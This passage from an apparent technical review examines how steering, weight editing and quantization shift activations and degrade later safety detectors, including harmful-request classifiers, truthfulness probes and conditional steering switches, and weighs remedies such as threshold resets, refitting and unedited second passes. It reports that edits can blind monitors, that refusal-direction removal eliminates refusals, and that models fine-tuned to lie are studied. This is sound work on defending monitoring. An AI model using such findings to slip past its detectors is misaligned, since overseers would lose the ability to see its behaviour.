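The classifiers in *Stories in Space* come closest to a direct test. The researchers steered along a classifier's own weight vector, which changes that classifier's score as much as any edit of the same length can. But as described earlier, the effect of a single-layer edit soon faded and the model's behaviour did not change. Edits that do change behaviour may therefore be the most likely to disturb a later detector. The paper reports classifier readings rather than error rates, so the number of extra false alarms or missed cases is unknown.

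The depth of the edit also matters. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes edits to a model's beliefs, meaning its estimates of the hidden state of the process that generated its input. When the researchers tried to read the new beliefs from later layers, edits in the final half of the model showed up clearly. The model partly undid earlier edits, and once one layer had done so, later layers tended to stay near their original values. A detector far above an early edit may therefore be safer than one just above a late edit.

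Activations can also shift without an edit. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) used altered images and sounds to imitate the effects of steering, so the shift came through the model's input.

More studies have examined how detectors fail on new prompts, but those failures have a different cause. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 55 kinds of harmful content on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data from the same source and 65% on prompts from other datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truthfulness classifiers failed on simple negations. No edit was running in either case, so we can't tell from these results how much harm an edit would do.

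### Two cases that can be calculated

When the edit and the detector are at the same layer, simple algebra gives the effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. It might seem that this difference would protect a detector from a steering vector for the same concept, but it doesn't. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, the steering vector is v = μ₁ − μ₀. A linear detector with weights w then gives

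w·(h − v) = w·h − (w·μ₁ − w·μ₀).

Subtracting v at a strength of 1 therefore lowers every score by the gap between the two classes' average scores, whatever w is. In the earlier example, harmful inputs scored 3 on average and harmless ones 0. After the edit, harmful inputs would average 0, and the detector would catch 5% of them instead of 91%. AUROC would not change, and lowering the threshold by 3 would fix the problem.

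An edit that removes the detector's own direction does worse damage. Shah and colleagues made this edit to test whether harmfulness lies along a single direction:

x′ = x − (x·w / w·w)w.

Since w·x′ is zero, the original classifier would give every input the same score, and no threshold could separate them. But when Shah and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited activations, average accuracy was 87%, compared with 90% originally. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, average accuracy stayed at about 89%, although average AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.90 and the worst classifier's AUROC was only 0.35. The models evidently held information about harmfulness in other directions too. They used only ten harmful prompts per category, so the exact figures are uncertain.

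A classifier can still detect a concept after an edit that targets a different one. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but a classifier for moral content still reached 100% accuracy. This was an easy case for the classifier because the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the moral-content directions. Neither study placed the classifier several layers above the edit.

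### A switch that reads before the edit

A switch is a detector that turns an edit on. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), in which the switch uses a condition vector c and the edit uses a separate behaviour vector v. The switch computes the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, the model adds αv at the edited layers for every token it generates.

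The researchers chose the condition layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison by searching for the combination that best separated prompts that met the condition from those that didn't. They searched only the first half of the layers, which tends to put the switch below the edit. For their switch on harmful requests, the table shows the layers and the share of prompts each model refused, both with the refusal edit always on and with the switch controlling it.

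| Model | Switch layer | Edited layers | Harmful refused: always on | Harmful refused: switched | Harmless refused: always on | Harmless refused: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 8 | 10–20 | 100.0% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 7 | 36–61 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| Danube 3 | 15 | 17–22 | 77.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 8 | Within 12–28 | 93.3% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
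| Zephyr | 2 | Within 10–28 | 99.3% | 88.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 | Within 15–24 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 8 | 15–31 | 99.1% | 83.3% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

All seven switches read below the first edited layer, so they receive clean activations. One switch for a narrower topic, hate speech in the smaller Qwen model, reads at layer 11, while the edit starts at layer 10. But CAST checks the condition only during the first pass over the prompt and applies the edit in later passes, so this reading should also be clean unless another edit is already running.

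CAST's success is good evidence for this placement, but it doesn't show that such a switch would still work after an upstream edit. The margins can be narrow. In Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal edit turns on when the similarity, which in the basic formula is the absolute cosine between h and c, is below 0.048. Another team's edit below layer 7 could change that similarity by about 0.05 by shifting the activation along c by only 5% of its length.

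Taking a switch's reading before any edit keeps the edits from affecting the switch, but earlier edits still affect later ones. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a system for the Kimi 2.6 model that reads the current type of reasoning at layer 36 and uses it to blend fixed steering vectors at layers 36, 38, 42 and 48. The edits at layers 38, 42 and 48 act on activations that earlier edits have changed.

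Switches can also fail for reasons unrelated to upstream edits. Sadeghi and Becker used a classifier at the end of the prompt to choose which questions to steer toward "I don't know". They wanted to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on questions where the model was wrong and inconsistent, and to at least halve the abstentions on questions it had answered correctly. Of the three models, only Qwen met both targets.

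### Switches that read steered activations

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, puts a gate at every edited layer. For each token's activation t, the gate sets a strength between 0 and 1:

g(t) = σ(θ·t + b), t′ = (1 − g(t))t + g(t)T(t).

σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1, and T is an existing edit, such as adding a steering vector. A gate of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a gate of 1 applies the full edit.

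To train the gates for toxicity, the researchers ran 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences through the unedited model. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced the averages to five dimensions and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. At run time, the gates receive activations from individual tokens instead of sentence averages, and all but the first gate receive activations already changed by earlier steering.

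The second mismatch may partly correct itself. Suppose a toxic token's score θ·t + b is 2 in the clean model, which gives a strength of 0.88. If earlier edits lower the score to 0, the strength falls to 0.5, and if they lower it to −2, the strength falls to 0.12. Later edits therefore become weaker the more earlier edits lower the score. Neutral text should receive little steering at any layer, so its activations should stay close to the calibration data.

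This works only if the edits move activations toward the neutral side of each gate. For toxicity they probably do, because the edits are meant to produce non-toxic text. In another experiment, the researchers steered text about bananas toward refusals but trained the gates to separate bananas from unrelated topics. Moving an activation toward a refusal does not necessarily move it toward the neutral side of the next gate, so the strength might not fall as the edit takes effect.

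The gains were substantial. The table shows toxicity on the TET prompts with and without gates. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| CAA, without → with gates | 13.67% → 8.64% | 4.51% → 3.48% | 14.19% → 9.79% |
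| Inference-Time Intervention, without → with gates | 16.50% → 11.79% | 6.97% → 3.17% | 18.76% → 13.84% |
| LinEAS, without → with gates | 9.78% → 3.98% | 6.50% → 2.26% | 15.57% → 12.80% |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (ReLU) | 5.18% | 1.64% | 12.89% |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (sigmoid) | 6.11% | 0.91% | 14.83% |

Gates fitted on clean activations can therefore work well on steered ones. The researchers think the mismatch has little practical effect because jointly trained gates, which learn from steered activations, perform about as well. But joint training also changes the edits, the objective and the way the gates learn, and one version replaces the sigmoid function. Joint training gave better results on Gemma and worse results on the smaller Qwen model, so these other changes could offset a benefit from learning on steered activations.

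A cleaner test would keep the edits fixed and refit each logistic regression in turn, with the earlier gated edits active. The researchers also edited attention outputs, where the shifts caused by earlier edits should be smaller than in the residual stream.

### Recognising a steered model

Steering can leave detectable traces in a model's activations. Shah and colleagues added random vectors of various sizes to attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rescaled the results to the outputs' original lengths. Linear classifiers distinguished steered from unsteered activations very well at most layers, though less well near the end. The classifiers also detected steering along the main harmfulness direction, and became more accurate as the steering got stronger.

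The rescaling may have made the random edits easier to recognise. Random vectors average to zero, so without rescaling they would leave the mean activation unchanged, and no linear classifier at that layer could beat a constant guess. Rescaling shrinks the natural part of the activation, to 71% of its length if the added part is equally long and at right angles to it. The classifiers could have been detecting that shrinkage, in which case they might miss random edits that aren't rescaled.

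In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report when they were being steered. They fine-tuned seven models on examples with concept vectors added about two-thirds of the way through the layers, along with examples that had random vectors or no edit. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of edits with new concepts, named the concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3% of edits.

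The two researchers model natural variation in activations as a normal distribution with covariance Σ. The detectability of an edit αv is then

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

so an edit stands out more if it is strong or points in a direction where activations naturally vary little. As this predicts, Gemma 2 9B reported almost no edits at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at a strength of 2.

The models had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than any unusual activation. Gemma rarely reported vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was below about 0.6, and it did not report 94% of random vectors of the same length. When the researchers trained and tested it with edits a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported steering on every clean input.

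### Warning that the calibration data are out of date

A developer could use a classifier for steered activations to tell when a detector needs recalibrating, but how easily the classifier recognises an edit doesn't show how much the edit harms the detector. A large shift at right angles to the detector's weights would trigger the classifier without changing any of the detector's scores. In the earlier example, a shift of one standard deviation along those weights raises the detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 26%. A classifier using the same score, with its own false-alarm rate set to 5%, would flag only 26% of the edited inputs.

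Averaging over many inputs would make the second shift obvious. Over 100 harmless prompts, the average score has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of 1 is ten standard errors. However, what users ask also changes over time, and this could cause a similar shift in the average.

A fixed set of test prompts avoids this problem. The developer stores the detector's scores on these prompts when calibrating it, then reruns them whenever the model or its edits change. Since the text is the same, any change in the scores beyond numerical noise must come from the model. This check also measures the change in the detector's score directly, which a steering classifier does not. The set should include prompts that trigger any switched edits. This proposal rests on reasoning alone, but it needs no classifier and little compute.

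Training the model to report steering is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning changes the activations that every existing detector reads. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%. Scaling the fine-tuning down by 10% recovered about 7 points, and the model still detected every edit in that test. The trained models were also easier to steer toward wrong answers, and one complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% for the original model.

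A more useful warning would predict whether an edit is too strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the first few generated tokens through the model with and without steering and compared activations at the edited layer and up to 15 layers later. A classifier then predicted whether the full reply would show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent. For difference-of-means vectors, its macro-F1 (an average over the three outcomes, from 0 to 1) was about 0.80 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. But the classifier predicts the quality of the reply, and an edit that produces a good reply can still disrupt a later detector.

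### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read before the first edit | No extra computation, but the earlier layer may be less informative | CAST uses it successfully in seven models |
| Reset the threshold | A set of harmless prompts run through the edited model | Tested on new prompts; only reasoned for upstream edits |
| Refit on edited activations | Labelled examples of both kinds, recorded again after each upstream change | New classifiers work after same-layer edits; little direct comparison with old ones |
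| Train on a mixture of edit strengths | Several recordings of each example, and possibly some accuracy | Only reasoned |
| Run a second, unedited pass | Up to one extra pass through the model | Used for comparisons; only reasoned as a fix for detectors |

Reading activations before the first edit is the simplest choice if an earlier layer is informative enough. Sadeghi and Becker's results are encouraging. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at a layer about 44% of the way through each model was within 0.004 of the best layer's. But in Shah and colleagues' tests on Llama, classifiers in the earliest layers missed many harmful prompts from a new dataset. An early detector also can't monitor anything that arises only later in the model, including the edit's effects.

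A developer can reset the detector's threshold without examples of attacks. The standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 harmless prompts and about 2.2 with 100. But a new threshold can't restore a detector's lost ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts, and the developer needs to check missed attacks separately. Tehabsim and colleagues found with new prompts that restoring the false-alarm rate can greatly reduce the number of attacks caught.

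Refitting a detector can restore the ranking if the information survives in another direction. Results from Shah and colleagues and from Reblitz-Richardson suggest that the information often survives, at least after one direction is removed. *LEACE* did compare the old classifier with a new one in its profession test, and refitting recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. A refitted detector may also do badly when the edit is off, which matters if a switch controls the edit or users can adjust the edit's strength.

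Training on a mixture of strengths addresses that case by making the detector rely less on directions the edit changes. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 3 standard deviations in each of two independent coordinates. A detector that uses both catches 99.5% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. If an edit lowers the first coordinate by 3, it catches only 68%. A detector that uses only the second coordinate catches 91% whether the edit is on or off. Mixed training would shift some of the detector's weight to the second coordinate, making it less accurate on clean activations, but its accuracy would vary less with the edit's strength. If the edit changes every direction that carries the concept, this approach helps little.

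A second pass can run the same text through the unedited model and give the detector those activations, so the detector's original calibration still applies. The two passes are identical until the edit, so only the layers between the edit and the detector have to run twice. In a 32-layer model with an edit at layer 10 and a detector at layer 20, those are layers 11 to 20, which adds about 31% to the computation needed to process the text. The second pass also needs memory for its own stored attention data.

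Fan and colleagues used an unedited pass in this way to isolate the effect of steering. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) applies a similar control to models fine-tuned to lie, by also running each transcript through the original model. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's internal state rather than the text. A detector that relies on such a state would lose its signal in a second, unedited pass. The second pass therefore suits detectors of harmful requests, which can work from the text, better than detectors meant to predict what the edited model will do.

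## Evidence from weight editing and model compression

Weight editing and model compression both change a model's parameters one layer at a time, so each change alters the inputs to later layers. Weight editing methods usually record new activations as they go. Compression researchers have also tested which target a later layer should be fitted to once its inputs have changed.

### How MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers

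Weight editing inserts facts into a model by changing its weights, for example so that it names baseball as Michael Jordan's sport. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. It edits the feedforward parts of several neighbouring layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, in five steps:

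1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find an activation z at the highest edited layer that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Starting at the lowest edited layer, record the inputs k to the weights about to change and the current activation h at the highest edited layer.
3. Divide the remaining error, z − h, by the number of edited layers left, including this one. The result, r, is the change wanted in this layer's output.
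4. Change the weights by Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R and K hold r and k for all the facts. C₀ summarises the layer's typical inputs and limits the effect on other knowledge.
5. Run the facts through the edited model and repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next layer up.

Suppose the error is 3, there are three layers to edit, and the first two edits each grow by half before they reach the top layer. Three equal edits of 1, calculated in advance, would add 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 and overshoot by 1. MEMIT also starts with an edit of 1, but it then recalculates the remaining error, which is 1.5. Its second edit is half of that, 0.75, which grows to 1.125 and leaves an error of 0.375 for the third edit to correct.

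The new recordings also update k. An edited layer adds Δk to its output, so if an edit to an earlier layer changed k after Δ was calculated, Δk would no longer equal r.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false statements into GPT-J. The new answer became more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME, an earlier method that inserts one fact at a time. On related facts that should not have changed, the model preferred the correct answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. The comparison with ROME does not isolate the benefit of new recordings, because MEMIT also edits more layers and fits all the facts together. The main experiments do not include a version of MEMIT that skips the recordings.

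Recording new activations does not fix a poorly chosen target. MEMIT uses the error at the highest edited layer to set the change at each lower one. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) compares this shared error with one computed separately for each layer, and finds that the two differ more the further a layer is from the highest edited layer. The paper's upper bound on the resulting error in the weights also grows with the number of facts in the batch. Steering vectors have a similar problem, since the best direction at one layer may not suit another.

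### Interference among many edits

Thousands of edits can also damage a model by repeatedly changing the same weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, the input and output directions along which a matrix has its largest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and the models' general abilities collapsed at about the same rate. REVIVE, a method that protects these directions, preserved much more of those abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

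*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process both images and text. Early edits changed many different parameters, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction, and overwrote earlier facts. The distribution of the models' activations drifted after only a few edits. An activation detector calibrated before the first edit might therefore need recalibrating long before the model collapsed, though the study did not test any detectors.

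*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that early edits made later ones more stable under lifelong normalization, which rescales the data used for each new edit with continually updated statistics. Successive weight changes also became nearly orthogonal and stayed limited in size. Without normalization, performance collapsed immediately. This result is consistent with the idea that editors should keep their calibration statistics current, but removing normalization is a more drastic change than freezing its statistics. Normalization with frozen statistics would be a better test.

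These failures mostly involve overlap and excessive size, which also complicate tests of several steering vectors. They would occur even if every edit were at the same layer, so they are weak evidence about upstream shift.

### How rounding errors build up

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a layer might have to store 0.37 as 0.4. The rounding changes the layer's output, so later layers receive slightly different inputs.

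*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on how such errors grow. If a later layer's computation adds an error of at most K times the error in its input, the bound multiplies the error by 1 + K at that layer. With K = 0.1 at each of 30 layers, an early error could grow about 17-fold.

Real models often do much better. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without calibration, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. When they applied the same rounding to a version of the model with random weights, the final error was 5.5 times as large, although the rounding approximated both sets of weights about equally well. Training must therefore have made the model better at limiting errors.

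To see how, let e be the error a layer inherits and n the error in what it adds to the residual stream. Then

‖e + n‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖n‖² + 2e·n.

If e and n are at right angles, the last term is zero and the squared error grows by ‖n‖² at every layer. In the trained model, n tended to point against e, so the last term was negative and cancelled about half of the growth from ‖n‖² over the first 48 of the model's 64 layers. When Chen and colleagues removed this opposition at layers 17 to 48, the final error relative to the activation's length almost tripled.

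This agrees with the earlier evidence that later layers partly undo changes, but rounding errors may be easier to absorb than steering vectors. Rounding errors are not directed at any particular behaviour, and in Gemma-2-9B random directions affected later layers less than concept directions did. Recovery also has limits in quantized models. *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) shows that errors from early quantized blocks keep growing in later blocks that still have their original weights.

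### Changing the inputs and changing the target

Most compression methods choose each layer's rounded weights so that its output stays close to a target on calibration text. W denotes the original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights, X the clean inputs, and X̂ the inputs that arrive from earlier quantized layers. The table compares three objectives in a one-dimensional example. In it, W is 1, the clean input is 10, earlier rounding has lowered that input to 8, and the available weights are multiples of 0.25.

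| Minimise | Inputs | Target | Chosen weight | Output in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖WX − ŴX‖² | Clean | Clean output, 10 | 1 | 8 |
| ‖WX̂ − ŴX̂‖² | Quantized | Original weights on quantized inputs, 8 | 1 | 8 |
| ‖WX − ŴX̂‖² | Quantized | Clean output, 10 | 1.25 | 10 |

The popular quantization method AWQ calibrates on inputs recorded from the unquantized model. Its rival GPTQ records new inputs after quantizing each layer, but it also computes its target outputs from those inputs, so it doesn't correct the error inherited from earlier layers. Refitting steering vectors with the earlier edits applied to both groups of examples has much the same weakness.

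*Quantization Error Propagation* introduces a method, QEP, that uses the third objective. Before rounding, it changes the weights to

W + αW(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

The strength α sets how much of the inherited error the layer's weights are adjusted to correct, from none at 0 to as much as possible at 1. In the example, full strength gives 1 + (10 − 8) × 8/64 = 1.25. With weights stored in 3 bits, adding QEP at half strength to GPTQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 10.88 to 7.90. The original model's perplexity was 5.47, so the correction removed just over half of the increase caused by quantization.

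*GPTAQ* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the third objective in a method that also adjusts the remaining weights after rounding each column. With both weights and activations stored in 4 bits, Llama-3-70B had a perplexity of 6.93 with GPTAQ, compared with 9.44 with GPTQ. Part of this improvement may come from a difference in calibration, which took account of rounded activations for GPTAQ but not for the GPTQ baseline.

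Li and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. When both calibrations used rounded activations, GPTAQ lowered perplexity from 7.78 to 7.36 and raised average benchmark accuracy from 68.6% to 69.6%. When neither did, perplexity fell less, from 7.80 to 7.68, but accuracy rose more, from 67.1% to 69.2%.

Both comparisons change the target but keep the calibration procedure the same, so they are good evidence that correcting inherited error helps. They do not show how much new recordings help by themselves. Comparisons between AWQ and GPTQ are less informative because the methods differ in other ways, and the results are mixed. In 3-bit tests by Li and colleagues, GPTQ had lower perplexity than AWQ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (9.04 against 10.47) but slightly higher perplexity on Llama-2-7B (6.88 against 6.75).

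### When correcting an inherited error backfires

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, shows that the correction in *Quantization Error Propagation* can increase the output error, despite that paper's proof that it never does. The counterexample is a network of two weights, both equal to 1, with an input of 1. Suppose rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without correction, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because the two errors almost cancel. A full correction first lowers the second weight to 0.909, and the same rounding error then lowers it to 0.809. The output becomes 0.89, so the error grows from 0.01 to 0.11.

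The example keeps the rounding errors fixed, but in practice they change with the weights. Such cancellation also seems rare. Guo measured the overlap between inherited and new errors as a ratio in two small language models. A half-strength correction backfires at a single layer only if this ratio exceeds 0.75, and it never exceeded 0.07. Guo also counted 60 published comparisons of quantized models with and without QEP. QEP helped in 53, and the other seven all used 2-bit weights and had perplexities above 1,000 with or without it.

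Overfitting to the calibration text is a more practical concern. On Llama-2-7B, QEP's perplexity was worse at full strength (8.17) than at half strength (7.90), which its developers attributed to overfitting. In Guo's tests on the small model Pythia-160M, a half-strength correction never increased a layer's error on the calibration text, but it increased the error on new text for 11 or 12 of the 48 weight matrices. *Diagnostic-Driven Layer-Wise Compensation for Post-Training Quantization of Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2026) sets a separate strength for each layer of a speech recognition model, whereas QEP uses one strength for the whole model.

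Judging each correction by its effect on the whole network does not avoid the problem. Guo chose strengths for groups of weights in two 8-billion-parameter models, using either the error in each group's output or the loss of the full network. Choosing by full-network loss gave lower perplexity in four of six comparisons on Qwen3-8B but in none of six on Llama-3-8B. In a follow-up on Llama-3-8B, it gave a loss per token that was 0.021 lower on the text used for choosing but 0.075 higher on *Pride and Prejudice*. Fitting steering edits jointly may carry a similar risk, especially with only 32 examples of each kind. By comparison, Li and colleagues calibrated on 128 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens in their main language-model tests.

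### Refitting an eraser while a model trains

An eraser can also go out of date while the layers below it are still being trained. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to turn a photograph into 128 numbers for transmission. The receiver should be able to tell whether the person is smiling but not whether they are male. The group argues that the encoder can learn to carry gender information in directions that a frozen eraser does not remove. They therefore refit a LEACE eraser every five epochs (passes through the training data), using recent outputs from the encoder.

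On a set of celebrity photographs, the refitted system classified smiles with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% when the group added an eraser after training. On another set of faces, with a different task, the figures were 75.6% and 52.7%. However, the eraser added after training was not out of date, because the group had fitted it to the finished encoder. It also hid gender slightly better than the in-loop eraser did, as a linear classifier recovered gender with 50.2% accuracy rather than 53.8%.

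The experiment therefore shows a large benefit from training the rest of the system with erasure in place. It does not measure how much information leaks past an eraser frozen partway through training. If the smile classifier in the after-training version learned only from unerased data, that mismatch may cause part of its loss, which refitting could reduce.

It is also unclear whether the eraser was responsible for the system's privacy. When the group turned off all the privacy measures, a stronger, nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 55.3% accuracy, the same as with the full system. A better test of refitting would be to freeze the eraser at several points in training, let the encoder continue training, and train a new classifier each time to predict gender.

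### What a later component should match

Compression is meant to preserve every activation, so any difference from the clean model is an error to correct, whereas steering is meant to change some activations. Suppose a formality edit at layer 10 moves activations at layer 20 by s, and a developer then fits a brevity edit at layer 20 using the third quantization objective. The fitted edit would subtract s as if it were inherited error, making the text less formal again.

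The brevity edit should instead be fitted to the activations of text that is both formal and brief. A developer could record these by running the clean model on such text, or could add the difference between the activations of brief and long examples to the activations that reach the brevity edit's layer while the formality edit is running. MEMIT is a closer analogy for steering than quantization is, because it first finds an activation that produces the new behaviour, then measures how far the edited model still is from it.

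For a detector of harmful requests, matching the clean model can be the right aim, because the request is the same whether or not an edit is running. If x and x̂ are the clean and edited activations for the same text, a developer could choose new weights ŵ and a new constant b̂ to minimise the average of

[(w·x + b) − (ŵ·x̂ + b̂)]².

The new detector would then read edited activations but be trained to reproduce the old detector's scores on the unedited ones. This needs no new labels, only the same text run with and without the edit. The text should include attacks as well as ordinary requests. The new detector would fail if the edit had removed the information it needs, and it would also copy the old detector's mistakes. The proposal is based on the analogy with quantization and has not been tested directly. Like running a second pass without the edit, it would not suit a detector meant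 to monitor the edited model's own state.

Calibration also tends to last longer in compression. Once a developer has quantized every layer, the weights normally stay fixed, so each correction keeps receiving the inputs it was fitted for. Steering edits may be less stable, because switches and users can change their strength.
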